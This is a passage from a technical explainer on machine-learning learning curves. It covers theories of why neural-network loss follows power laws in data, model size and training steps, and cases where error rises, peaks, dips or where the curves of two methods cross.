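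When the rule to be learned labels real numbers "yes" above some cut-off and "no" below it, the error falls as 1/n. The training examples show only that the cut-off lies between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes", and with evenly spread inputs this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the inputs are whole numbers, the error falls exponentially instead, because the learner makes no more errors once the training examples include the numbers that occur closest to the cut-off on either side.

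The two examples differ in whether an opponent in a guessing game can keep asking questions forever. On the real line, the opponent can always ask about another point inside the remaining gap, and both answers are still possible. With whole numbers, a single "yes" leaves only finitely many cut-offs, so the questions run out. Bousquet and colleagues prove that an exponential rate is achievable exactly when no such endless sequence of questions exists. In a harder version of the game, the opponent asks about more and more inputs at once, and every combination of answers must remain possible. If this version can go on forever, arbitrarily slow rates are unavoidable.

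The memoriser's problem falls into the arbitrarily slow category because any labelling of its infinitely many kinds is allowed. Its error can still follow a power law for a given source. With s = 2, the error falls as n^(-0.5), but another source could have s = 1.1 or a still heavier tail, so no single rate covers all sources. The theorem does not rule out an exponent such as 0.3, because the exponent depends on both the learner and the source.

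Hanneke and Moran extended the theorem in 2026 to noisy labels and to sets without a perfect rule. The best achievable excess error then falls exponentially for finite sets. For infinite sets, it falls almost exponentially, faster than n^(-1/2), or arbitrarily slowly. Noise changed the memoriser's curve from exponential to 1/n because squared error depends on how accurately the learner estimates averages. The finite case stays exponential despite noise because the error rate depends only on whether the learner identifies the more common answer, and the chance that a majority vote gets this wrong falls exponentially.

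Practical algorithms may do worse than the best possible one. They usually choose a rule with the fewest training errors. With noisy labels, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) finds that this approach's rate is exponential, faster than n^(-1/2), or arbitrarily slow, and that the almost exponential case does not occur. Bousquet and colleagues found that even without noise, some versions of this approach are arbitrarily slow for some sets of rules where an exponential rate is achievable.

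The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, can have either an exponential or a power-law curve. Viering and Loog describe two cases. If two equally common classes lie far enough apart, the classifier fails only when all n training examples come from the wrong class, so its error is 2^(-n), or about one in a million with 20 examples. In the other case, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of one class equals the input. The classes now overlap, and the error is

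error(n) = 1/3 + (3n + 5)/(2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

The excess error is about 1.0 percentage point at 10 examples and 0.014 points at 100, which is close to a power law with exponent 2. The asymptote of one-third is higher than the Bayes error of one-quarter because copying a single noisy label is not the best use of the data.

Viering and Loog also report an early experiment with neural networks on four artificial problems. Exponentials fitted best on the two problems with yes-or-no inputs, and power laws fitted best on those with continuous inputs, though the differences were not always clearly significant. The cut-off examples would suggest this pattern, because a finite number of yes-or-no inputs allows only finitely many rules, while continuous inputs always leave finer distinctions to learn.

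## Why neural networks follow power laws

Neural networks learn their own features of the input during training, so the results for simple learners do not carry over directly to them. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for their power laws. The first attributes the exponent to the dimension of the data, the second to the frequency of the skills the data require, and the third to the distance over which words in a text are related. The fourth attributes it to the network's output layer and the number of training steps. These explanations predict different exponents for language models and differ on whether fresh data or longer training lowers the loss.

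### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Photographs of one cup on a table may have a million pixels each, but they vary in only a few ways, such as the camera's angle and distance. They therefore lie near a curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. Its intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions along it. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that a network divides this surface into small pieces and fits a simple function on each. The power law's exponent follows from this proposal in three steps.

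1. Cutting a d-dimensional cube of side 1 into small cubes of side s gives s^(-d) pieces, so N pieces have a side of N^(-1/d).
2. Within a piece, a linear approximation to a smooth function misses by about s².
3. The squared error is then about s⁴, or N^(-4/d). Excess cross-entropy shrinks at the same rate because it is also quadratic near its minimum.

Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces, which justifies the second step. N is the number of parameters here, because Sharma and Kaplan assumed unlimited data.

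*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to sample size. A network large enough to fit every training example makes its errors between the examples. The distance from a new case to the nearest training example therefore takes the place of s. This distance shrinks as n^(-1/d), so the exponent is again about 4/d. With d = 10, halving the distance takes 1,024 times as much data and cuts the excess loss to a sixteenth, so the exponent is 0.4. With d = 40, it is 0.1. The loss can fall faster if the function to be learned is unusually simple.

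Bahri and colleagues call this regime resolution-limited. They contrast it with a variance-limited regime, in which a small network is trained on far more examples than it has parameters. Its trained weights differ from their infinite-data values by random amounts whose variance is proportional to 1/n, so the excess loss has an exponent of 1 regardless of the dataset. This is the classical result for models with a fixed number of parameters. Networks with about 1,000 parameters had exponents close to 1 on various datasets.

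The 4/d rule works well on artificial tasks, in which a "teacher" network with random weights labels the inputs and a "student" network learns to imitate it. The experimenter sets the dimension by choosing how many inputs affect the teacher. Sharma and Kaplan used between 2 and 19 inputs and found model-size exponents close to 4 divided by the dimension they measured inside the student. They also added together the outputs of two teachers with three inputs each. The combined data have six dimensions, but a student can learn the two parts separately, and the exponent corresponded to a dimension of about 3. In similar experiments, Bahri and colleagues found that the exponents for sample size were also close to 4/d.

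Results on real data are mixed. Sharma and Kaplan's rule matched the model-size exponent for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, but Bahri and colleagues found a less clear relation for sample size on standard image sets. They also found that merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images strongly affected it. This fits the idea that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels, although in kernel regression the target function matters too.

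The rule does poorly on language. Sharma and Kaplan measured an intrinsic dimension of at least 90 in GPT-2, while the model-size exponent of 0.076 that OpenAI researchers had reported implied about 53. They pointed out that this does not contradict the theory, because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent. The 0.076 came from a fit without an asymptote. Barkeshli and colleagues later included one when they fitted the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and got 0.35, which implies a dimension of 11 or 12, even further below the measured value. The measured dimension is also uncertain, because the method relies on distances between nearest neighbours and becomes less reliable above about 20 dimensions. Barkeshli and colleagues add that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold.

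### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. The network learns each quantum either completely or not at all, starting with those that are useful most often. If the kth most often useful quantum helps with a share of cases proportional to k^(-(α+1)), a network that has learned the first K quanta has an excess loss proportional to K^(-α). If each quantum also takes a fixed number of relevant examples to learn, the excess loss falls as a power of the sample size, with the same exponent as the memoriser in the previous section, which is α/(α+1) in this notation.

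Unlike an answer that the memoriser has stored, a skill such as addition also covers inputs that the network has never seen.

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks. Each input consists of a subtask label and 100 bits, and the correct answer is whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Each subtask uses a different set of three bits. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, which gives a predicted data exponent of 0.29. Small networks trained on 10,000 to 5 million examples roughly followed the predicted line. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, generally earlier for the common subtasks, and the overall curve was smooth because it averaged hundreds of these drops.

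This shows that the mechanism can produce a power law when the data have the right structure, but it is less certain that language has that structure. In the Pythia language models, Michaud and colleagues found some tokens whose loss dropped at one model size, but most tokens improved at several sizes, so each of these would have to depend on several skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites more recent work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average loss.

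Michaud and colleagues also sorted a model's predictions into clusters that might represent skills. They tentatively reported that the cluster frequencies follow a power law matching the measured model-size exponent, 0.083. The fit that produced this exponent did not include an asymptote either. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Pythia losses with an asymptote, they got an exponent nearly twice as large, which casts doubt on the match.

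The model also predicts that if the model-size exponent is α, the data exponent is α/(α+1), which is always smaller. The Chinchilla runs have a model-size exponent of 0.35, so their data exponent should be 0.26, but it is 0.37. For Barkeshli and colleagues' two-layer language models, the prediction is again 0.26, but the measured average is 0.51. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which the network starts learning some skills only after it has learned others. This makes the exponents for model size and training steps equal, which is closer to published results.

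### From word counts to a limit on learning

Words are easier to count than skills. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the kth most common word in a text is roughly proportional to k^(-s), with s close to 1. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives a limit on learning curves from this law in three steps.

1. If s is above 1, the number of different words in a text of t words grows as t^v, with v = 1/s. This is Heaps' law. The full version assumes that the words are independent draws, though a weaker version allows some dependence between them.
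2. The total uncertainty (entropy) of the text is then a constant amount per word plus an extra amount that grows at least as fast as t^v. Linguists call such growth Hilberg's hypothesis. Dębowski proves this step for a stylised text in which every word refers to a fact, repeated references always give the same fact, and earlier facts never fully determine new ones. The memoriser's source in the previous section is of this kind.
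3. The extra uncertainty per new word shrinks no faster than t^(-(1-v)). No learner can predict new text better than the information in its training text allows, so its excess loss cannot shrink faster either.

The data exponent is therefore at most 1 − v. Measurements with text compression programs show that v is about 0.8 in many languages, so the limit is about 0.2. The refitted Chinchilla exponent, 0.37, is well above that. Dębowski instead compares the limit with OpenAI's 2020 data exponent of 0.095, but that exponent also comes from a fit without an asymptote.

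The conflict doesn't refute the theorem. The compression measurements used up to billions of words, while the Chinchilla runs used up to 500 billion tokens, and v may be different at that larger scale. The limit also applies to the test passage that is hardest to predict from the training text, whereas published losses are averages over test passages.

### More text makes longer context usable

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from how far back in a text a model can find useful information. With more training text, the model can learn to use words from further back.

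Cagnetta and colleagues derive the learning curve from two statistics. The first is H_m, the uncertainty about the next token given the m tokens before it. H_m falls as m grows, and they assume that the gap between H_m and its limit shrinks as m^(-γ). The second is the correlation between tokens m places apart, which they assume weakens as m^(-β). This β is unrelated to the data exponent in the Chinchilla formula.

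1. A training text of n tokens shows how often each pair of tokens occurs m places apart, with a random error proportional to n^(-1/2).
2. A model can use a correlation only if it is stronger than this noise. Setting m^(-β) equal to n^(-1/2) gives the longest usable distance, which grows as n^(1/(2β)).
3. If the model makes good use of all the tokens within that distance, its loss is close to H_m at that distance. The excess loss is therefore proportional to (n^(1/(2β)))^(-γ), or n^(-γ/(2β)).

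Neither statistic comes from a learning curve, so the prediction has no adjustable parameters. Cagnetta and colleagues got β by counting token pairs. There are far too many possible contexts to get γ by counting, so they used the losses of trained models. A model's loss with m tokens of context cannot be below H_m, and as the training text grew, the losses for short contexts converged to nearly the same values across several kinds of network.

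| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes about 20% of the excess loss.

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained language models from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured slopes agreed with the predictions for all 8 points on WikiText and up to 10 of the first 12 on TinyStories. A single slope could match by luck, so they also plotted a separate learning curve for each context length m. The theory implies that these curves coincide after dividing n by m^(2β) and multiplying the loss by m^γ. The curves did coincide, and the match visibly worsened when the researchers moved either exponent far from its measured value. The exception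 was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves seemed to line up better with β between 0.6 and 0.7.

The third step assumes that a model quickly learns to use context once it is within reach. The losses for contexts of up to 12 tokens fell faster than the overall loss, which supports this assumption. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

Dębowski's limit on the exponent, 1 − v, equals γ when the uncertainty approaches its floor as m^(-γ). In this theory, a learner would reach that limit if its usable context grew in proportion to its training text. On both texts the usable context grows more slowly, so the predicted exponents are lower than γ.

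These tests cover only a small part of the range that matters for current models. The usable context reached a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models train on trillions of tokens and have context windows of 100,000 or more. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that. The predicted exponent uses only the first, so according to the theory, the exponent should change once the usable context grows past about 32 tokens. The researchers also compared slopes in the total loss, without subtracting a floor. If the floor is well above zero, the exponents for excess loss would be higher than 0.185 and 0.141, which might explain part of the gap between these values and the Chinchilla exponent.

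### The softmax output layer

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores y_i into probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i) / Σ e^(y_j)

A probability close to 1 requires a large gap between the best score and the rest. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks approach such probabilities slowly, for reasons that have little to do with the data. In the simplest case, the scores are already in the right proportions and the network only has to make them all larger. Let w be their overall size.

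1. If the top two scores differ by w·g and the top token is almost certainly correct, the loss is about ln(1 + e^(-w·g)). This is sizeable only for inputs where g is smaller than about 1/w. The share of such inputs is proportional to 1/w, so the average excess loss is too.
2. The slope of a loss proportional to 1/w is proportional to 1/w². Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in proportion to the slope, therefore increases w at a rate proportional to 1/w².
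3. Growth at this rate makes w³ proportional to the training time t, so w grows as t^(1/3).
4. The excess loss is proportional to 1/w, and therefore to t^(-1/3).

Halving the excess loss takes eight times the training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. This sum is proportional to the number of steps if the learning rate is constant. The data affect the constants but not the exponent, provided that the correct probabilities are strongly peaked and w is large but still well below its final value.

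In simulations with a one-layer network, the loss followed this power law when the correct probabilities were peaked and fell almost exponentially when they were nearly flat. The exponent stayed at about one-third when Liu and colleagues added layers, gave the inputs a power-law structure, or switched to classifying handwritten digits.

The Pythia models, whose training curves have exponents near one-third, fit this account, as does OLMo, another public family. In Pythia, the spread of the scores grew at roughly the predicted rate early on, then stopped growing while the loss kept falling. Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to weights that change direction instead of size, which the derivation above doesn't cover. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmax functions inside a transformer that determine which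 earlier tokens it attends to. Each softmax can add its own t^(-1/3) term to the loss.

Liu and Gore regard the power law in data as a by-product of a power law in training time, since tokens and steps usually increase together for language models. On this view, the number of steps limits training, rather than the amount of unique data. Once a dataset is large and varied enough, further passes over it could lower the loss as much as new text would.

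To support this, they fit the Chinchilla runs and another collection, Farseer, with the exponents fixed at one-third. The fits are good, but this is weak evidence because a wrong exponent can still fit well if the asymptote shifts to compensate, as in the earlier image fits.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

The explanations based on skills and context assume that the data contain power laws. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power-law learning curves require this. They drew a random graph of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, and generated sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. All points appeared about equally often, and neither the graph nor the sequences contained a power law. Two-layer transformers trained to predict the next point still had power-law learning curves, with an average exponent of 0.75. The results were similar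 on a graph whose number of links per point follows a power law.

Counting the moves would also produce a power law. It amounts to estimating a fixed table of probabilities, so the excess loss would fall with an exponent of 1, as it does for any model with a fixed number of parameters. A power law therefore does not require special data. The lower exponent of 0.75 still needs explaining, and Barkeshli and colleagues do not derive it.

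They then moved towards real language in stages. They generated the simplest text from a table of word pairs, so each token depended only on the one before it. They generated more complex text with small transformers they had trained on web pages.

| Training sequences | Data exponent | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the random graph | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Text from a table of word pairs | 0.55 | 0.98 |
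| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The model-size exponent was about half as large for web text as for word-pair text, while the data exponent was nearly the same. The similar data exponents are hard to explain with the context account, because longer context cannot lower the loss on word-pair text, where only the last token helps predict the next. Cagnetta and colleagues' mechanism may dominate on their texts, but it isn't necessary for a data exponent of this size.

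The results are also hard to reconcile with Liu and Gore's explanation, although Liu and Gore cite them as evidence that power laws can arise without power laws in the data. All of these networks end in a softmax, and all had exponents well above one-third. The random graph may be a special case because all moves from a point are equally likely, so there is no single most likely token, but this is not true of web text. Tuning the learning rate and batch size for each amount of data is also unlikely to explain the gap, since Liu and Gore expect such tuning, if anything, to make the exponent for data slightly lower than the one for training time.

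### One pass or many

Some of these disagreements arise because the researchers ran different experiments. Training once through n tokens is a different algorithm from training on n tokens until the loss on held-out text stops falling, so the two have different learning curves. In one-pass training, more data also means more steps, so the curve doesn't separate their effects on the loss. With repeated training on a fixed dataset, the steps can continue until only the amount of data limits performance.

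Michaud and colleagues argue that a network trained on a fixed dataset misses rare skills because the dataset has too few examples of them. In a single pass, the network misses them because rare examples contribute little to each update, so the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. Both arguments give an exponent of α/(α+1), so researchers cannot tell from a matching exponent which mechanism is responsible.

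Cagnetta and colleagues ensured that neither model size nor computation was a limit, whereas Liu and colleagues followed the loss during single training runs. Exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 in the first setting and one-third in the second could therefore both be correct. Liu and Gore suggest another way to reconcile them. They propose that the statistics of the text set the exponent early in training, when the model's probabilities are still fairly flat, and that the softmax sets it later, when the probabilities are peaked. But Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of text, so their points are not early stages of one run.

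Three experiments would help to separate the softmax account from those based on data.

| Experiment | If the data set the exponent | If the softmax sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of steps, with repeated text in place of new text | The loss levels off sooner | The loss falls as before, if the text is varied enough |
| Same network, trained on texts with different statistics | The exponent differs between texts | The exponent is one-third for every text |
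| Same data, with an output layer and loss that do not use softmax | The exponent stays about the same | The one-third exponent disappears |

The first experiment addresses the dispute about unique data most directly. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the skill model to derive a formula for repeated training, on the grounds that further passes over the same text create no new rare skills. In that formula, parameter count and the amount of unique text together limit how many skills a model learns. If Liu and Gore are right, unique text should matter much less once there is enough of it.

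Other experiments could distinguish between the data-based accounts. If skill frequencies cause the power law, resampling a dataset so that all skills are equally common should turn the curve into something closer to an exponential. If longer context is the cause, scrambling a text so that tokens more than 20 places apart are unrelated should make the curve flatten once the usable context reaches 20 tokens. If dimension is the cause, changing the number of independent inputs should change the exponent, as it does in the teacher-student experiments. All of these comparisons need a fitted asymptote, because omitting it could make an exponent of one-third look like the values that Cagnetta and colleagues predict.

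## Curves that get worse, jump or cross

A measured error curve can rise because one training subset was unlucky, and averaging over more subsets then removes the rise. But Loog and Viering (2022) write in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* that the true average error can also rise with more data, and that many researchers do not expect this.

One example uses a fair coin. A program estimates the probability of heads, initially assuming that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Before any toss it predicts 0.5, which is correct, so its expected cross-entropy loss is 0.693, the lowest possible. After one toss its estimate moves to one-third or two-thirds, and the expected loss rises to 0.752. With many more tosses, the expected loss falls back towards 0.693.

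### How a rare case can spoil the fit

More data can hurt even without a lucky starting guess. In an example from Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, a model multiplies its input by a single number, the slope. Least squares picks the slope with the smallest total squared error on the training set. The data source produces two kinds of case:

- Common cases have an input of 0.1 and an output of 1, so they need a slope of 10.
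- Rare cases, one in 100,000, have an input of 1 and an output of 1, so they need a slope of 1.

No slope fits both kinds of case, and the best compromise is very close to 10 because nearly all new cases are common. A training set without rare cases gives a slope of exactly 10. A rare case strongly affects the fit because its input is ten times that of a common case. With one rare case and m common ones, the slope is (1 + 0.1m)/(1 + 0.01m), which gives the following results.

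| Training examples | Chance of any rare case | Slope with one rare case | Squared error on common cases with that slope | Expected squared error overall, times 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 1.0 | 0.81 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.7 | 0.68 | 87.8 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 5.5 | 0.20 | 101.4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.2 | 0.007 | 87.6 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9.9 | 0.0001 | 81.7 |

Going from 1 to 100 examples makes a rare case 100 times as likely to be in the training set, but the damage it does falls only to a quarter of its earlier level, so the expected error rises by 24%. Beyond about 100 examples, the common cases increasingly outweigh the rare one, and the damage shrinks faster than the chance of including the rare case grows. It still takes about 10,000 examples to bring the expected error back to its level with one example.

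If the common input were 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the rare cases were rare enough, the error would peak near 10,000 examples. Loog and colleagues prove that such a rise can occur at any sample size for linear models without an intercept (a constant added to the prediction), under three standard losses. An intercept would prevent the rise in this example, since both outputs are 1, but they found another example where the error rises even with an intercept. Regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, does not reliably prevent the rise either. When they made the rare case more common, at 1%, the error fell steadily without a penalty but rose at some sample sizes with a small one.

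On a plot, this fault appears as a broad hump at no particular sample size, caused by a few very bad fits. It is easy to miss because an analyst who trains on 30 subsets of 100 examples has only about a 3% chance of including even one rare case. Searching the whole pool for extreme inputs is a better check than looking at the curve.

### Peaking

On a peaking curve, the error falls, climbs to a sharp peak and then falls again. The peak usually comes where n is close to the number of features (the measurements in each input) or the number of parameters. Loog and Viering trace the first observation of peaking to 1989, in a linear classifier. Neural-network researchers now call peaking "sample-wise double descent", while "double descent" alone usually refers to a similar peak in a plot of error against model size.

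Error can rise with more training data because the model fits noisy data exactly. Suppose that the true output is the average of two measurements. The first training example has measurements 1 and 1 and output 1. Many pairs of coefficients fit it, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest pair, 0.5 and 0.5, which is correct. The second example has measurements 1 and 1.01, and noise raises its output from 1.005 to 1.1. Only the coefficients −9 and 10 fit both examples exactly. For a new case with measurements 0 and 1, the prediction jumps from the correct 0.5 to 10. With a third example, an exact fit would usually be impossible, and least squares would start to average out the noise.

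With many features, near-coincidences like this are almost unavoidable when n approaches the number of features, d. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives approximate formulas for independent, normally distributed features. If σ² is the noise variance and the squares of the true coefficients add up to 1, the excess error is

(1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n) when n is below d

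σ²·d/(n − d) when n is above d

In the upper formula, the first term shrinks as the examples provide more information about the coefficients, and the second grows as the exact fit amplifies the noise. The values below are for 1,000 features and a noise variance of 0.01. Nakkiran found that the formulas agreed with simulations in this case.

| Training examples | Excess squared error |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 |
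| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

Increasing the training sample from 900 to 990 examples makes the excess error five times as large, leaving the model no better than one that always predicts zero. An analyst who stopped at 990 would conclude that more data was harmful, although another 110 examples would cut the excess error to a tenth of its value there. The curve would seem to fall smoothly if it were measured only at 600, 1,200 and 2,400 examples.

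The main remedy is regularisation, which prevents the huge coefficients. Loog and Viering report that the best penalty removes the peak for data like these, but the analyst has to tune it carefully. Removing features moves the peak to a smaller n. The peak's position is harder to predict for nonlinear models, because there can be one peak where n equals the number of features and another where n equals the number of parameters. If a peak remains, the analyst should fit a power law only to sample sizes well beyond it.

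### Dipping

On a dipping curve, the error falls at first, then rises and never returns to its lowest value, even with unlimited data. According to Loog and Viering, this requires a model that cannot represent the best rule and training that minimises something other than the plotted error. The second condition is common because error rates are hard to minimise directly, so most classifiers minimise a smoother substitute.

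A hypothetical blood test shows how the two combine. Half of all patients are sick. Every healthy patient has a reading of 0. Nine in ten sick patients have a reading of 1, and the rest have −99, a code for a missing value. The nearest-centroid classifier averages the readings in each class and assigns a new patient to the class with the closer average.

If the training set contains no missing values, the average for sick patients is 1. The classifier then misclassifies only the patients with missing values, who are 5% of all cases. A single missing value, coded as −99, among fewer than 100 sick patients makes their average negative. Readings of 1 are then closer to the healthy average, and the error jumps to 45%.

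| Sick patients in the training set | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 50 | 45% |

With no data, the classifier could only guess and would be wrong half the time. Training on one patient from each class lowers the error to 9%, but with more patients it rises to 45% and stays there. A classifier that minimised the number of training errors would have kept its cut-off between 0 and 1, with an error of 5%. A decision tree, which can use two cut-offs, would make no errors once it had seen all three readings.

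Real causes are usually less obvious. Loog and Viering mention decision trees that got worse with more data when the label depended on whether the number of switched-on features was odd or even. They also include negative transfer, where extra training data from one source worsens performance on another. In an extreme artificial case, every linear classifier trained with a standard kind of substitute loss approaches an error of 100% as the data grow.

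On a plot, a dip looks like the rising side of a peak, so the first check is whether n is close to the number of features. If it isn't, a more flexible model or a training loss closer to the plotted measure may help. A more general safeguard is to compare each new model with the best earlier one on validation data and switch only if the new one is significantly better. Loog and Viering report that, with high probability, this keeps the error rate from rising, but it can slow learning.

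### Sudden drops

Some curves stay almost flat over a range of sample sizes and then fall abruptly. The error may never rise, but the improvement from adding data grows before it shrinks. Theorists had predicted such drops, also called phase transitions. Yan and colleagues identified some by eye in the curves of small neural networks, and knew of no earlier examples on real datasets. Rescaling the features to similar ranges removed the drops in every case, which suggests that the networks had high error at smaller sample sizes because they were hard to train, not because they had too little data.

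If a learning curve plateaus before a sudden drop in error, a power law fitted to the plateau would wrongly predict that more data won't help. High training error on the plateau is a sign that the network hasn't learned even the examples it has. The obvious response is to rescale the features and retune the network at those training sizes. If the drop remains, measurements at more closely spaced sizes will show whether it is a single step or a steep slope.

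### How common these faults are

Yan and colleagues built the *LCDB 1.1* database in 2025 partly to answer this question. It covers 265 public classification datasets, all tables of measurements. The first version had 28 learning methods, including decision trees, support vector machines, naive Bayes and a small neural network. Each curve starts at 16 training examples and averages 25 repeats, from five test splits with five further splits each. The computation took about 600,000 processor-hours.

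To test whether a curve rises, Yan and colleagues find the two sample sizes with the largest increase in average error from the smaller to the larger. They then use a paired t-test over the 25 repeats to check whether chance could explain the increase. Searching many pairs makes false alarms more likely, so they divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs (the Bonferroni correction). A curve that runs up to about 1,100 examples has 50 sizes and 1,225 pairs, so its threshold is 0.004%. They use a similar test on sets of three sizes to check whether the middle point is significantly above the straight line between the other two, a sign that the gains do not shrink steadily. A curve is ill-behaved if either test gives a significant result.

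They applied the same tests to the older *LCDB 1.0*, after interpolating its coarser curves to the same number of points.

| Share of curves | *LCDB 1.1*, raw features | *LCDB 1.1*, standardised features | *LCDB 1.0*, raw features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rises | 10.4% | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| Gains do not shrink steadily | 10.8% | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| Ill-behaved (either) | 14.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% |
| Peaking | 4.7% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
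| Dipping | 7.8% | 7.2% | 4.6% |

Mohr and colleagues concluded from *LCDB 1.0* that the large majority of curves are well-behaved. Yan and colleagues call this premature, because the earlier analysis compared only neighbouring sizes and did not count significant violations. But about 86% of the curves in the newer database pass both tests, so the two groups disagree more about emphasis than about whether most curves are well-behaved. The newer database also has more datasets and methods, so the finer grid may not explain all of the increase in failing curves from 8% to 14%.

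The published version adds four newer methods, which raises the overall figure to about 15%. Yan and colleagues found enormous differences between methods.

| Method | Ill-behaved curves, raw features |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% |
| Small neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 27.9% |
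| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |
| TabNet (a deep network for tables) | 74.3% |

Linear discriminant analysis is closely related to the classifier on which peaking was first seen, and its peaks came where n was about equal to the number of features, as the theory predicts. The sigmoid support vector machine mostly dipped. Many of the small network's peaks occurred because training processes the examples in batches, and at certain values of n the last batch held only one or a few examples, which disrupted the optimisation.

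Feature scaling made little difference overall. Part of the fall from 14.4% to 11.8% may have occurred because two naive Bayes methods cannot run on standardised features and so had no curves to count. But scaling had a large effect on some individual methods. Rescaling each feature to the range 0 to 1 cut the ridge classifier's share from 17.0% to 4.2% but raised the nearest-centroid classifier's from 7.9% to 21.5%.

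These figures describe methods with their default settings, and nobody yet knows how many of the faults would remain after tuning. They also cover only classification of tabular data, mostly with far fewer examples than large neural networks train on. The test for dipping compares the curve at the last measured size with its values at earlier sizes, so a curve that ends on a peak counts as a dip. The faults still matter for fitting a formula, because the typical squared fitting error of the shifted power law was more than ten times as large on curves that rise as on curves that do not.

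### Crossing curves

Two well-behaved curves can cross, so a comparison at one training set size can be misleading. *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) compared decision trees with logistic regression, which separates two classes with one weighted sum of the features. Logistic regression tended to be better on small training sets and trees on large ones, often within the same dataset. Viering and Loog report that the curves crossed on 15 of the 36 datasets. They also cite a comparison of logistic regression with naive Bayes in which 7 of 15 pairs crossed. Datasets too small to reach the crossing point may explain why some researchers have claimed that curves do not cross.

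A simple model has few quantities to estimate, so a small sample is enough to fit it fairly well, but its asymptote is higher if it cannot represent the true pattern. A tree can keep adding branches as the data grow. For two power laws with the same exponent c, the crossing point is

n = ((b₂ − b₁)/(a₁ − a₂))^(1/c)

where model 1 has the higher asymptote and the smaller scale. The small and large networks invented earlier, with errors of 0.12 + 0.8·n^(-0.4) and 0.06 + 2.3·n^(-0.4), cross at 3,125 examples.

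The small network would look better in a pilot study with 1,000 examples, with an error of 17.0% against 20.5%, but it is the wrong choice for a project that will go on to collect 30,000. More test cases or repeats would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong network.

Measuring error at two sizes in the pilot can show that the curves may cross. Between 500 and 1,000 examples, the large network's error falls by 4.6 percentage points and the small one's by 1.6. The gap is closing quickly, so the analyst should keep both candidates and compare them again as data arrive.

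Crossing curves also cause errors in automated searches for the best method. Successive halving trains many methods on a small sample, drops the worst, and repeats with more data for the rest. Yan and colleagues ran it on five methods whose curves rarely cross and on five whose curves often do. It almost always found the best or second-best method in the first group, but did so less often in the second, because it can drop a method early that would have done best with more data. Starting with a larger sample or dropping fewer methods per round lowers that risk but requires more computation.

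## How to judge whether a curve has levelled off

A power-law curve has levelled off only when the remaining error above its asymptote is too small to matter. Analysts cannot measure this excess directly, because the asymptote lies beyond the data. The recent slope is measurable, but even when it is gentle, more data may still remove a lot of error.

### Two curves through the same points

On a linear axis, a power law looks flat long before the error stops falling. The error of the example classifier, 0.08 + 1.2·n^(-0.4), falls from 27.0% at 100 examples to 9.2% at 100,000, but 90% of that fall happens in the left-hand tenth of the plot, so the rest looks like a plateau.

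A curve with no asymptote looks much the same. The earlier pure power law through the classifier's errors at 100 and 1,000 examples, about 0.81·n^(-0.24), makes 83% of its fall in the same tenth. On log-log axes, the classifier's curve bends away from the pure power law's straight line, but only late.

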